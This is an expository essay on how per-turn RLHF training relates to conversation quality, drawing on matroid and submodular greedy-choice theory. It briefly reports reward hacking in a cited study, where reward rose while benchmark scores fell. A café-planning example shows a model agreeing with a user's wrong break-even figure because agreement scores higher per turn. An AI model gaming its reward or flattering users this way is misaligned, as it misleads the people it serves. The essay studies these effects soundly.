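# When does good per-turn behaviour add up to good long conversations?

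## What does it mean to train and judge a chatbot one turn at a time?

A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. A developer turns one into a chatbot by training it further to answer people's messages. Much of this further training works on one reply at a time. A human or machine rater sees the conversation so far and two possible replies, then picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the chosen reply. Many tests have the same form. But people use chatbots in conversations, where they ask questions, object, add details they had left out, and return the next day. Computer scientists call a choice greedy if it takes whatever scores best now without looking ahead. Greedy choices add up to the best possible whole in some problems but not in others. Whether they do so in conversation depends on what the training optimises and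 what one means by a good conversation.

Suppose a student tells a model that she got 1/7 for the chance that two dice add up to seven, and asks whether that is right. The model replies that the answer is 1/6, because six of the 36 pairs add up to seven. She asks why there are 36 pairs and not 21. The model explains that a two and a five can come up in two ways, depending on which die shows which number. She then asks whether the chance of an eight is also 6/36, and the model answers that it is 5/36, because a double four can come up in only one way.

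A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, so this conversation has three. The *history* is everything in the conversation before the model's next reply. At the third turn, it includes both earlier exchanges and the question about the eight, and without those exchanges the word "also" would make no sense. A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that turns a history into a reply. Strictly, the rule gives probabilities over replies, since a model can answer the same history in different ways.

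### How preferences become a score

The usual way to shape a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI version, which later researchers treat as the standard. About 40 contractors wrote sample replies, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors also ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into *preference pairs*, each made up of a history and two replies to it, one preferred and one rejected. They used these pairs to train a *reward model*, which predicts the contractors' judgements and gives any reply a score. Finally, the policy wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the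 model trained on the sample replies.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simple formula linking scores to preferences. If one reply scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73% for a one-point lead and 88% for a two-point lead. The formula uses only the difference in score between two replies to the same history. Adding ten points to every possible reply at turn five would therefore change no prediction. This means that comparisons between pairs of replies can't establish whether a high score at turn two is worth as much as a high score at turn five, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add up scores across turns.

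Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. They use the same kind of pairs, and what the policy can learn from them appears to be limited in the same way.

### From a conversation to a training example

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected their pairs from live conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. For reinforcement learning, the researchers extracted the prompts from this dataset and trained the policy to write one response to each.

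Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) write the conversion in symbols in *Regressing the Relative Future*, with the user's messages as x₁ to x_H and the model's replies as y₁ to y_H. Everything up to and including x_H becomes fixed context, and training optimises only y_H. In the dice lesson, the model would write new answers to the question about the eight, while the two earlier replies would stay as recorded and be neither rewarded nor penalised. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common practice of turning a longer conversation into several such examples, one per turn. The reply about 1/6 then gets its own example, which ends before the student mentions the number 21.

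In this training, the model reads the whole conversation so far and can learn to use it well, but the score for its reply does not depend on anything that happens afterwards.

Decision theorists call a problem like this a *contextual bandit*, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The learner sees a situation, picks one option and receives a reward. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) defines it as reinforcement learning in which every episode is one step long. Ouyang and colleagues used the word "bandit" for their training environment, which presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, gives a reward and stops. This was a mild simplification for them because chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts used for their reward model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) still models the standard pipeline the same way.

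A *Markov decision process* adds a rule for how each choice changes the next situation. In Gao and colleagues' version of dialogue, the state is the conversation history, the action is the reply, and the rule is how the user responds, which is partly random. Suppose the model had answered the student's first message by asking how she had counted. She would probably have described her 21 pairs right away, and the rest of the lesson would have gone differently. In the bandit version, her next message is already written in another training example, so nothing the policy does in this one can change it.

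### Current practice, and what is not public

Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe training on one reply at a time as normal. Baldo and colleagues write that policies are typically trained on one user-facing reply at a time. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues write in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) that most widely used RLHF tools have single-turn objectives, and *DIAL* (2025) describes RLHF's optimisation as generally limited to single-turn responses. These are general remarks, not counts, and researchers who propose a multi-turn method have some reason to make the gap look large. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that research has moved on to optimising entire conversations, but developers may not use those methods in their products.

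Published training recipes are better evidence. *EngGPT2* (2026) turns a conversation with *n* model replies into *n* preference examples, each with the full history up to that point, which is the unrolling Lambert describes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's recipe in unusual detail. Its multi-turn preference pairs differ only in the last turn. The paper reasonably explains that if two conversations differed in several places, a rater might prefer the second reply in one and the third in the other, which would make the verdict ambiguous. The two datasets built for multi-turn conversation supply 10,000 of the 259,922 preference prompts, just under 4%. Language models wrote both datasets. In one, the earlier user messages are paraphrases of the final question or independent questions related to it, so no reply in those histories influenced the next user message.

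The label "multi-turn" therefore needs some care. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of multi-turn dialogues and single-turn prompts. The main reward comes from preference comparisons, with extra scores for coherence with what the user said earlier. Those coherence scores measure how well a reply fits the conversation so far, rather than how the conversation turns out. Long tool-use sessions are not necessarily multi-turn conversations either. *Olmo 3* also draws on recorded sessions in which the model searches the web or scientific papers over many steps, but each session contains only one user message.

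Chatbots are often tested one turn at a time too. The one chat benchmark in *Olmo 3*'s main results, AlpacaEval 2, compares replies to single instructions, although a separate tool-use test includes some exchanges with simulated users. Bai and colleagues compared models by having a crowdworker talk to two at once and pick one of their replies at every turn, so the win rate is the share of turns a model won. Because the conversation continues from the chosen reply, its history mixes replies from both models, and neither has to continue a conversation built only from its own replies.

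The leading companies' practices are much harder to establish. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown. Outsiders have no firm basis for saying how much of a commercial chatbot's training data comes from late turns, who wrote the histories, or whether any part of the reward covers a whole conversation. The claim that developers train turn by turn is well supported for open recipes but is an inference for the most used systems.

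### What could make a conversation good

To judge whether good turns make a good conversation, we need some measure of the whole conversation. There are at least four candidates: the sum of the turn scores, the score of the worst turn, the final outcome, and the state the conversation leaves the user in. Imagine two longer versions of the dice lesson, each with four turns, and an invented score out of ten for each turn.

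| | Turn scores | Sum | Worst turn | Homework answer | Similar problem a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson A | 9, 9, 2, 9 | 29 | 2 | right | cannot solve it |
| Lesson B | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 28 | 7 | wrong | solves it |

In lesson A, the model writes out polished solutions, gives a wrong formula at the third turn and corrects it at the fourth, and the student copies down the right answer. In lesson B, the model gives hints, and the student understands the method but makes an arithmetic mistake. Lesson A is better when judged by the sum of the turn scores or the homework mark, while lesson B is better when judged by its worst turn or the student's later ability. Only the sum and the worst turn can be calculated from the turn scores, because the same eight scores could go with any homework mark and any amount of learning.

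Baldo and colleagues trained on conversations of up to four replies and used the mean of the turn scores as the reward. The mean and the sum rank conversations of equal length the same way, but they can disagree when lengths differ. Six turns at 6 points beat four turns at 8 on the sum (36 against 32) but lose on the mean. Both measures also assume that points at different turns are comparable, which preference pairs do not guarantee. Bai and colleagues came close to the worst-turn view in a footnote. They saw no good reason to use the raw preference score as the reward, and suspected that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst cases.

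Jiang and colleagues reward outcomes, such as a resolved support issue or a purchase. The outcome a company records, such as a purchase, may not be the one the user would choose. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) considers the user's own view in an experiment where a language model, playing a child or an expert, rated single exchanges. A language model also judged whether that user would be satisfied with a full five-turn conversation. The experiment treats these as two separate rewards and plots one against the other. Satisfaction at the end is still only part of the user's state. For example, the student may well leave lesson A happier than she would leave lesson B.

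### Three ways for good turns to fail

Even once we have settled on a measure, good turns can fail to add up to a good conversation for three separate reasons, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

A score for a single turn may ignore how the reply affects later turns. If raters compare the replies "1/6, because six of the 36 pairs add up to seven" and "How did you count the pairs?", many will prefer the first because it answers the question, even though the second might have exposed the student's mistake a turn earlier. Baldo and colleagues treat it as known that training on next-turn rewards favours the immediate turn at the expense of the conversation. But a rater judging one turn can still prefer the question because of where it leads, and Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had some reason to think ahead because they had to carry on from the reply they picked. The more important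 issue is how much the score accounts for later turns. Ideally, it would equal the reply's long-run value, which is the total reward expected from that point on.

A different problem arises when the conversation histories used in training are unlike those in use. Gao and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning a change in the inputs between training and use, and designed their multi-turn method, REFUEL, to address it. The training histories come from some other model or from raters' selections. In Bai and colleagues' data, workers on the helpfulness task always continued from the better reply, while workers trying to provoke harm always continued from the more harmful one. In an *on-policy conversation*, by contrast, the model itself wrote the earlier replies, so its own habits are part of the history. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on single replies, the share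 that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such opening is harmless, and a reward model that scores it after a history from another source has little basis for penalising it, but a patient who reads it turn after turn has more reason to object. The researchers thought that training on the model's own conversations might let the reward model detect such repetition, but in that setting, too, scores on an outside benchmark eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

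Small error rates can also accumulate, even with a far-sighted score and perfectly matched histories. If a model fails at 1% of turns, independently each time, the chance of completing 50 turns without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly four in ten conversations contain at least one failure. If a conversation is judged by its average turn score, failures lower the score by about the same amount at any length, because they still make up about one turn in a hundred. If it is judged by its worst turn, as it might be when the subject is a drug dose, a model that rarely fails on single replies will fail in a large share of its long conversations.

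## When does taking the best option at every step give the best whole?

Taking the best option at every step is called greedy choice. Mathematicians worked out decades ago when it succeeds, on problems such as laying cables and placing sensors. Their strongest result is for sets of items whose values simply add up, where greedy choice gives the best possible total under certain conditions. Later results allow the items' values to overlap, then their order to matter, and then each choice to reveal new information. In these wider settings, greedy choice is usually guaranteed to achieve only a fixed share of the best possible total, and sometimes not even that.

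### Spanning trees and matroids

Suppose an engineer wants the cheapest network that connects four towns, A, B, C and D. The possible cables are A–B (which costs 1), B–C (2), A–C (3), C–D (4) and B–D (5). Mathematicians call the cheapest such network a minimum spanning tree, and a greedy method called Kruskal's algorithm finds it. The engineer repeatedly takes the cheapest remaining cable, skipping any that would close a loop, until all the towns are connected. Here she takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C, and takes C–D. The total is 7, and no other network costs less.

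This works because of the structure of the sets she may build. Call a set of cables *allowed* if it contains no loop. The allowed sets have two properties:

- *Heredity:* every subset of an allowed set is allowed. Removing a cable can't create a loop.
- *Augmentation:* if one allowed set has more members than another, the larger set has some member that can join the smaller one and leave it allowed.

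A family of sets that includes the empty set and has heredity is an *independence system*. If it also has augmentation, it is a *matroid*. In his lecture notes *Matroids*, Erickson (2013) traces the idea to Hassler Whitney, who generalised the linear independence of vectors in 1935.

Augmentation is the less obvious property, and Kuhn's *Algorithm Theory* explains why cables have it. Take the smaller set {A–B, B–C} and the larger set {A–C, C–D, B–D}. The smaller set joins A, B and C into one cluster and leaves D out. A loop-free set can have at most two cables among those three towns, so at least one of the larger set's three cables must reach D. Here C–D and B–D both do, and either can be added to the smaller set without closing a loop. The same counting argument works for any number of towns.

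An allowed set is *full* if nothing more can be added to it. In a matroid, all full sets have the same size, because if one were smaller than another, some member of the larger set could be added to it. Every full network here has three cables, so the engineer can give each cable a weight of 10 minus its cost and look for the heaviest network instead of the cheapest. The theory is usually stated in terms of maximising weight.

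### The Rado–Edmonds theorem

Suppose every item has a weight of zero or more, and a set's value is the sum of its items' weights. A greedy chooser keeps adding the heaviest remaining item that leaves her set allowed, until she can add no more. According to the Rado–Edmonds theorem, she ends with the greatest possible total *for every choice of weights* exactly when the independence system is a matroid. The textbook chapter *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope* credits Richard Rado (1957) with proving that greedy choice works on every matroid, and David Gale (1968) and Jack Edmonds (1971) with proving that matroids are the only independence systems on which it works for every choice of weights.

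The chapter proves Rado's half by an *exchange argument*, which starts from an optimal set and swaps the greedy choices into it without loss:

1. Let G be the items chosen so far, and suppose that some optimal full set B contains all of them. This is true at the start, when G is empty.
2. The chooser now adds an item y. If y belongs to B, then B still contains all her choices.
3. If y does not belong to B, begin with G and y and use augmentation to bring in members of B until the new set is as large as B. This new set, B′, contains y and every member of B except one, which we can call z. Since B′ contains all of G, z is not in G.
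4. The chooser could have taken z instead of y, because G together with z is a subset of B, and heredity makes every subset of B allowed. She took the heaviest item available, so y weighs at least as much as z.
5. B′ therefore weighs at least as much as B. It is optimal too, and it contains all her choices, including y.

The same reasoning applies to each of her later choices. When she stops, her set is full and lies inside an optimal full set of the same size, so the two sets are identical.

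Erickson proves the converse by constructing weights that make greedy choice fail whenever augmentation fails. Suppose X and Y are allowed sets and X is larger, but no member of X outside Y can be added to Y. Let *m* be the number of items in Y. Each item in Y weighs *m* + 2, each remaining item in X weighs *m* + 1, and everything else weighs zero. The chooser takes all of Y first, since its items are the heaviest and heredity allows every part of Y. She can then add nothing with positive weight, so her total weight is *m*(*m* + 2) = *m*² + 2*m*. But X has at least *m* + 1 items, each weighing at least *m* + 1, so its total weight is at least (*m* + 1)² = *m*² + 2*m* + 1, which exceeds hers by at least one. For example, with one item in Y and two in X, the weights are 3, 2 and 2, and she gets 3 instead of 4.

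If a system is not a matroid, greedy choice fails for some weights, but it may still work for the weights in a particular problem. Erickson's example is a student picking classes that don't overlap in time. One long class can rule out several short ones, so the system is not a matroid, and greedy choice can fail if the classes differ in value. If they all count equally, though, a greedy rule still finds the largest possible number of classes.

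*Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm* (Edmonds, 1971) lines up the items of each full set in a matroid from heaviest to lightest, and shows that the greedy set is at least as heavy as any other at every position. Its lightest item is therefore at least as heavy as the lightest item in any other full set, so the greedy set is best by worst item as well as by sum. Of the two dice lessons, by contrast, one had the better sum and the other had the better worst item. Greedy choice on a matroid also requires only the ranking of the weights, not their sizes.

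### How much a greedy chooser can lose

Without augmentation, the loss can be large. *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with six items. Item *s* weighs 1.01, item *t* weighs nothing, and *u*, *v*, *w* and *x* weigh 1 each. The chooser may take any of the items *s* and *t*, or any of the other four, but not items from both groups. She takes *s* first because it is the heaviest, and then she can add only *t*. Her total is 1.01, just over a quarter of the 4 she would have had by taking *u*, *v*, *w* and *x*.

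The *rank quotient* measures how far a system is from being a matroid. An allowed set is maximal within a collection of items if no other item in the collection can be added to it. Each collection gives a fraction, the size of its smallest maximal set divided by the size of its largest, and the rank quotient is the lowest of these fractions. For a matroid it is 1. In the example, the maximal sets within {*s*, *u*, *v*, *w*, *x*} include {*s*} and {*u*, *v*, *w*, *x*}, so the fraction is 1/4. No collection gives a lower fraction, because no allowed set has more than four members.

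The Hausmann–Jenkyns–Korte bound guarantees that a greedy chooser gets at least the rank quotient times the optimum, for any non-negative weights. In the example, she gets 1.01, just above the bound of 1, which is a quarter of 4. Korte and Hausmann (1978) give a short proof in *An Analysis of the Greedy Heuristic for Independence Systems*. It lowers a threshold from the heaviest weight to zero and counts how many items of a set lie above it at each level. Adding up these counts over the whole descent gives the set's total weight. At every level, no other item above the threshold can join the greedy items there, so their number is at least the smaller size in the fraction. The optimal set's count is at most the larger size. The ratio of the two counts therefore never falls below the rank quotient, and neither does the ratio of the totals. In the example, the greedy set has one item above every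 threshold below 1.01, while the optimal set has four above every threshold below 1.

For some common problems, the bound guarantees a fixed fraction of the best total. Suppose a teacher pairs up pupils and has a score for each possible pair. If she always takes the highest-scoring pair still available, each choice rules out at most two pairs from any other arrangement, and neither scores higher than the pair she chose. She therefore always gets at least half of the best total. Korte and Hausmann prove more generally that if a set has to satisfy *k* separate matroid conditions at once, the rank quotient is at least 1/*k*. In other families of problems, though, the quotient shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. One example is choosing points in a network so that no two are neighbours, because a central point can rule out any number of others.

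The bound also depends on adding up gains rather than costs. For example, three points in a row might have costs 1, 2 and 1,000, where neighbours can't both be chosen and the chooser must continue until she can add no more points. She first takes the end point that costs 1, which rules out the middle point and forces her to take the other end for 1,000. The middle point alone would have been a complete set at a cost of 2. Korte and Hausmann use a case like this to show that, for minimisation outside matroids, no fixed ratio limits how far the chooser's total can exceed the lowest possible one, because a low-cost first step can commit her to a high-cost later one.

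### When each addition is worth less

So far, each item has had a fixed value, but an item's value often depends on what the chooser already has. Suppose four villages lie in a row and a phone company can afford two of three possible masts. Mast A covers villages 1 and 2, mast B covers 2 and 3, and mast C covers 3 and 4. Mast B adds two villages if it is built first, but only one if A or C is already up.

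This is *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, define it by comparing the gain from an item *x* in two situations. If A is part of a larger set B, and *x* is in neither, then

f(A ∪ {*x*}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {*x*}) − f(B),

where f gives the value of a set. The guarantees below also require that the empty set is worth nothing and that adding an item never lowers the value. A greedy chooser now picks the item with the largest *gain* at each step.

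If the chooser may take any K items, she gets at least 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K of the optimum. This share is 75% for two items and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as K grows. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) shows that each greedy choice closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap to the optimum, which is the main step of the proof. Adding all K optimal items to what she has would close the whole gap. Because of diminishing returns, the items' separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close at least 1/K of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well as that item. After K steps, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original gap is left.

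The mast example reaches this bound exactly. Each of the three masts would cover two villages if chosen first, so a greedy planner may pick the middle one. That halves the gap from four villages to two. Either outer mast then adds one village, which halves the gap again. She ends up covering three villages, while the two outer masts would have covered all four.

A matroid can impose tighter limits than "any K items", and the guarantee then drops to one half. Suppose a planner can put one mast on a hill and one in a valley. The hill mast can face either the east village or the west village, while the valley mast can reach only the east village. Each option adds one village at the start, so she may begin by pointing the hill mast east. The valley mast then adds nothing, and she covers one village instead of two. According to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint*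 (Feldman and Ward, 2026), the guarantee of one half dates from 1978, and a more elaborate, randomised method that achieves 1 − 1/e on every matroid took about 30 years to find. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no method that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee more in general.

These guarantees are for the worst case, and there are two ways to get a better figure for a particular problem. Liu and colleagues describe one based on *curvature*, the largest share of its stand-alone value that any item loses when all the others have already been chosen. If no item can lose more than half, the guarantees rise to 67% on any matroid and 79% when any K items can be chosen. If no item loses anything, values add up and greedy choice is optimal again. The other way is to check a finished solution. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain that the optimum can't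 exceed the value already reached plus the K largest gains still available. After the planner puts up the middle mast and one outer mast, the only gain left is one village, so no plan could cover more than four.

Diminishing returns can also fail, because some items are worth more together than apart, as a lock and a key are. Researchers measure this with a number γ between 0 and 1, defined so that the separate gains of several items always add up to at least γ times their joint gain. If γ is 1, the function is submodular. For choosing any K items, the greedy guarantee is 1 − e^(−γ), which falls gradually as γ falls and is about 39% when γ is one half. Feldman and Ward recently proved that plain greedy choice has no similar guarantee on matroids. For any γ below 1, there are problems in which the greedy share of the best possible value falls towards zero as the number of items grows.

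In their construction, only one of two particular items can be chosen, and all the others can be taken freely. A greedy chooser takes the one worth twice as much at the start, but the other would have made all the remaining items more valuable. When γ is one half, their formulas give a greedy total below about 3.04 however many items there are. Choosing the other item gives a total of about 7.3 with a thousand items and 14.2 with a million, and the gap grows slowly but without limit. Other researchers had already shown that a *randomised* greedy method does keep a fixed guarantee in this setting, though for this γ it is only one ninth.

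### When order matters

In all of these problems the chooser ends up with a set whose value doesn't depend on the order in which she picked its members. But many decisions play out over time, and then the order can matter. Erickson describes a scheduling problem in which each task takes a day and has a deadline, with a penalty for missing it. Suppose a tax form is due on day 1 with a penalty of 50, a library book is due on day 1 with a penalty of 10, and a job application is due on day 2 with a penalty of 80. Someone who always does the task with the largest penalty first starts with the application and misses both other deadlines, for a total penalty of 60.

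A greedy planner can still find the best schedule, because the cost depends only on which tasks are on time, and the sets of tasks that can all be on time form a matroid. She goes through the tasks from the largest penalty down and commits to each one that still fits. She commits to the application and the tax form, finds that the book no longer fits, and then puts the tasks in order of deadline. Her cost is 10, the lowest possible. She succeeds because she can rearrange her choices before acting on any of them, which the person who decides each morning cannot do.

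For problems in which the order can't be rearranged, the theory works with sequences, which it calls strings. Write M ⊕ N for sequence M followed by sequence N. Three properties matter:

- *Prefix monotonicity:* f(M ⊕ N) ≥ f(M). Adding actions at the end never lowers the value.
- *Diminishing returns:* an action adds at least as much after a sequence as it would after any longer sequence that begins the same way.
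- *Postfix monotonicity:* f(M ⊕ N) ≥ f(N). Putting actions in front of a sequence never makes the result worth less than that sequence alone.

Streeter and Golovin (2008), in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, proved a guarantee for sequences with all three properties. With K actions of equal length, a greedy chooser gets at least 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K of the best sequence's value. This fraction is about 0.67 for five actions and 0.65 for ten, and never drops below 0.63. One of their examples is running several randomised programs, one after another, on a hard problem, where the score is the chance that at least one run succeeds. Each run helps only if all earlier runs have failed, so returns diminish, and a failed run does not harm later ones.

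Postfix monotonicity is easy to overlook because it has no counterpart for sets, which have no order. Without it, greedy choices can do far worse than the best plan. Suppose a market trader has ten days. On any day she can trade normally and earn 1, or hold a closing-down sale and earn 1.01, after which she can earn nothing more. Adding days at the end never lowers her total, and no action becomes more profitable as time passes, so prefix monotonicity and diminishing returns both hold. Postfix monotonicity fails, because a sale followed by nine normal days is worth less than the nine normal days alone. A greedy trader holds the sale on the first day and ends with 1.01. The best plan is to trade normally for nine days and hold the sale on the tenth, for 10.01.

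Full postfix monotonicity is more than the guarantee needs, however. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *String Submodular Functions with Curvature Constraints*, keep the other two properties and replace it with a condition on the greedy choices themselves. Let Gᵢ be the first *i* greedy actions and O the best sequence of K actions. The condition is

f(Gᵢ ⊕ O) ≥ f(O) for every *i* from 1 to K − 1.

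In words, a chooser who made a greedy start and then carried out the whole optimal sequence would end up with at least as much as the optimal sequence gives by itself. The greedy start may waste time, but it must not spoil what comes later. This condition applies only to greedy starts, so other sequences may do damage.

The proof follows the one for sets. Suppose that after *i* greedy choices the chooser carried out all of O. By the condition, the K actions in O would together close at least the whole gap between her value at that point and the optimum, so at least one of them would close at least 1/K of it. Because of diminishing returns, that action would add at least as much if she took it immediately, and her next greedy action adds at least as much as that action would. The argument fails at its first step for the closing-down sale, because once the sale has happened, carrying out the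 best plan closes none of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate what guarantee remains when the condition fails. For any opening, they add its value to that of the optimal sequence, then subtract the value of the opening followed by the optimal sequence. They divide the difference by the opening's value and call the largest result over all openings σ. The guarantee for K steps is then (1/σ)(1 − (1 − σ/K)^K), which is the familiar bound when σ is 1. For the trader, σ is about 9.9 and the formula gives 10%, which is what the greedy trader gets.

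The condition is somewhat hard to check because it involves sequences longer than the K steps available. *Bounding the Greedy Strategy in Finite-Horizon String Optimization* (2015) gives a version that uses only sequences of at most K steps. For example, if there are ten steps and the chooser makes four greedy choices, then takes the last six actions of the optimal sequence, the result must be worth at least 40% of the value of the four greedy choices plus 60% of the optimum. The same must hold for every other switching point, with the percentages adjusted to match. Checking this still requires knowing the optimal sequence, which is usually unknown. *On Bounds for Greedy Schemes in String Optimization based on Greedy Curvatures* (2024) addresses that problem with computable bounds, again under conditions weaker than submodularity.

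### When each choice reveals something

Someone who makes a series of choices may also learn as she goes. Golovin and Krause consider someone who installs sensors one at a time and sees whether each one works before installing the next. If a sensor is broken, she can, for example, cover the same area again. A solution is then a policy that picks each location based on everything she has seen so far, rather than a fixed list of locations.

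Their condition, *adaptive submodularity*, extends diminishing returns to this setting. It requires that the expected gain of any unselected item, given what the chooser has observed, never increase as she selects more items and sees how they turn out. If expected gains are also never negative, a greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best adaptive policy with the same number of choices, even though the best policy may plan for every possible observation.

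A policy is still guaranteed 39% of the optimum if every choice has at least half the expected gain of the best one available. Extra steps raise the guarantee, so a greedy policy that makes twice as many choices as another policy achieves at least 86% of that policy's value.

Adaptive submodularity fails when information is worthless by itself but makes a later choice valuable. Golovin and Krause use treasure hunts to show how badly a greedy player can do in such cases. In a simple version, a treasure lies in one of 1,024 boxes, each equally likely, and ten sealed notes each give a different binary digit of the box's number. The player may open eleven things in total and scores only if she finds the treasure. Opening a note can't score, while opening a box has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so a greedy player opens eleven boxes and succeeds about 1% of the time. A player who reads the ten notes first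 always succeeds. As she reads, the expected gain from opening the right box rises from almost nothing to certainty, which adaptive submodularity rules out.

The greedy player can succeed if she uses a different score. If she counts how many boxes she has ruled out, the first note is worth 512, while opening a box is worth about two on average. She therefore reads notes, and after ten choices she knows where the treasure is. Golovin and Krause make the same point about diagnosis, where a doctor runs tests to find out which illness a patient has. The reduction in the probability of the remaining explanations is adaptive submodular, so choosing each test by how much it reduces that probability is close to optimal. Whether greedy choice works can therefore depend on how each step is scored, even when the final goal stays the same.

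Golovin and Krause point out another limit of the framework. It covers choices that reveal fixed facts, such as whether a sensor is faulty or which box holds the treasure, but does not directly cover choices that change those facts. A chatbot's reply may do this by changing what the user believes or wants.

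## Does a conversation meet the conditions for greedy choice?

A few conversations meet them exactly. Suppose a traveller writes out three questions about a trip and sends them one at a time, whatever the model answers, and the score for each answer doesn't depend on the earlier answers. The items are the possible replies, grouped by turn, and a set is allowed if it contains at most one reply per turn. Mathematicians call this a *partition matroid*. It has augmentation because a larger allowed set must cover some turn that a smaller one leaves empty, so the larger set's reply for that turn can be added to the smaller set. The conversation's score is the sum of the scores for each answer, so picking the best reply at every turn gives the best conversation.

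The greedy chooser in the theorem takes the heaviest item first, so she might settle the third turn before the first. A chatbot has to choose in time order. This makes no difference for the traveller, because a choice at one turn uses up nothing at another, but it can matter a lot with other matroids. Suppose the model may run only one web search in the whole conversation, and a search would add 1 point at the first turn, 2 at the second and 5 at the third. The sets with at most one search also form a matroid. A chooser who could see all three turns would search at the third and gain 5 points, but a model that takes each gain as it comes would search at the first and gain 1.

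The answers the traveller gets might also overlap, for example if two of them recommend the same museum and the recommendation counts only once. The total then has diminishing returns, and greedy choice in time order still achieves at least half of the best possible total. If we added the replies from the best possible conversation to the ones the model gave, diminishing returns mean that each would add no more than it would have added at its own turn. At that turn, the model chose the reply that added most. Together, the added replies therefore contribute no more than the model's own replies did, so the best total is at most twice the model's.

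### Replies that change later turns

Most people read an answer before they write their next message. Suppose a woman planning a café tells a model that she will break even at 40 customers a day, and asks if that sounds right. She has forgotten the rent, and the true figure is 60. At the second turn she will ask how many staff to hire, and at the third how much to borrow. The model can agree or correct her at the first turn, and it can change its answer at the second. The invented scores below, between 0 and 1, rate each reply by itself.

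| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, then plan for 40 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Agree, then retract | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Correct, then plan for 60 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Correct, then back down | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A greedy model agrees, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. At the second turn it plans for 40 customers, because 0.5 is more than 0.2. It ends with 1.6, although it could have reached 2.2.

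The history includes every earlier reply, so two conversations that part at the first turn never meet again, even if all the later words are the same. The possible conversations form a tree, and each one is a path through it. Call a set of replies allowed if they all lie on a single path. Heredity holds, since removing a reply leaves the others on the same path. Augmentation fails as soon as two paths diverge, and three replies are enough to show it. Take "agree" at the first turn as one allowed set, and "correct" followed by "plan for 60" as another. The second set is larger, but neither of its members can join the first, because no conversation contains both. (It would be more realistic to allow only unbroken conversations that start at the first turn. That version loses heredity as well, since the second reply can't stand without the first.)

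The rank quotient, which measures how far a system is from being a matroid, is 1/3 for three turns and 1/*T* for *T* turns, because a single reply can rule out a path of *T* others. Greedy choice would get at least that fraction of the best total if it could take the highest-scoring reply anywhere in the tree, since that reply scores at least a third of any three-turn total. A chatbot that chooses replies in time order doesn't have this guarantee. If one opening scores 0.01 and leads only to replies that score 0, while another scores 0 and leads only to replies that score 1, the chatbot takes the first and ends with a total of 0.01, however long the conversation.

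In this tree, the user's reactions are certain. Real users are unpredictable, so the model needs a policy that covers many possible messages rather than a single path. The matroid theorems do not directly cover that case, so the mapping is only an analogy there. But greedy choice already fails when the user's reactions are certain.

### The conditions for sequences

The results on sequences seem to fit dialogue better because they allow order to matter. But they assume that the same actions are available at every step, and a reply such as "yes, 40 is right" makes sense only after certain messages. We can work around this by treating every reply as available at every turn and giving misplaced ones low scores.

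If turn scores are never negative, prefix monotonicity holds, since adding another turn can't lower the total. Postfix monotonicity fails, because it requires that putting turns in front of a sequence never brings the total below what the sequence would score alone. Suppose the model agrees and then follows the best conversation in full over three more turns. The correction now scores 0.2, because the café owner has just heard the opposite, and the two later replies score 0.4 each, because she has stopped trusting the model's figures. The four turns total 1.8, while the last three would have scored 2.2 by themselves. Liu and colleagues also list a weaker condition that applies only to greedy starts, but it fails too, because agreeing is the greedy start.

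That condition would still hold at this point if the concession had only wasted time. If the late correction still scored 0.6 and the replies after it 0.8 each, the four turns would total 3.0. So judging an early mistake requires knowing how much it lowers the scores of later replies, which a reply's own score doesn't measure.

Diminishing returns also fail, because an earlier reply can make a later one more valuable. Staffing advice might be worth 0.5 before the wrong figure is corrected and 0.8 afterwards. Clarifying questions have the same effect. Suppose someone asks when the last train leaves, and she could equally likely mean any of the four lines that serve her station. A guess is right a quarter of the time. Asking which line she means has no immediate value, but it makes the next answer certain to be right. A greedy model guesses, and two different guesses help her half the time,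 while a model that asks first always helps her by the second turn.

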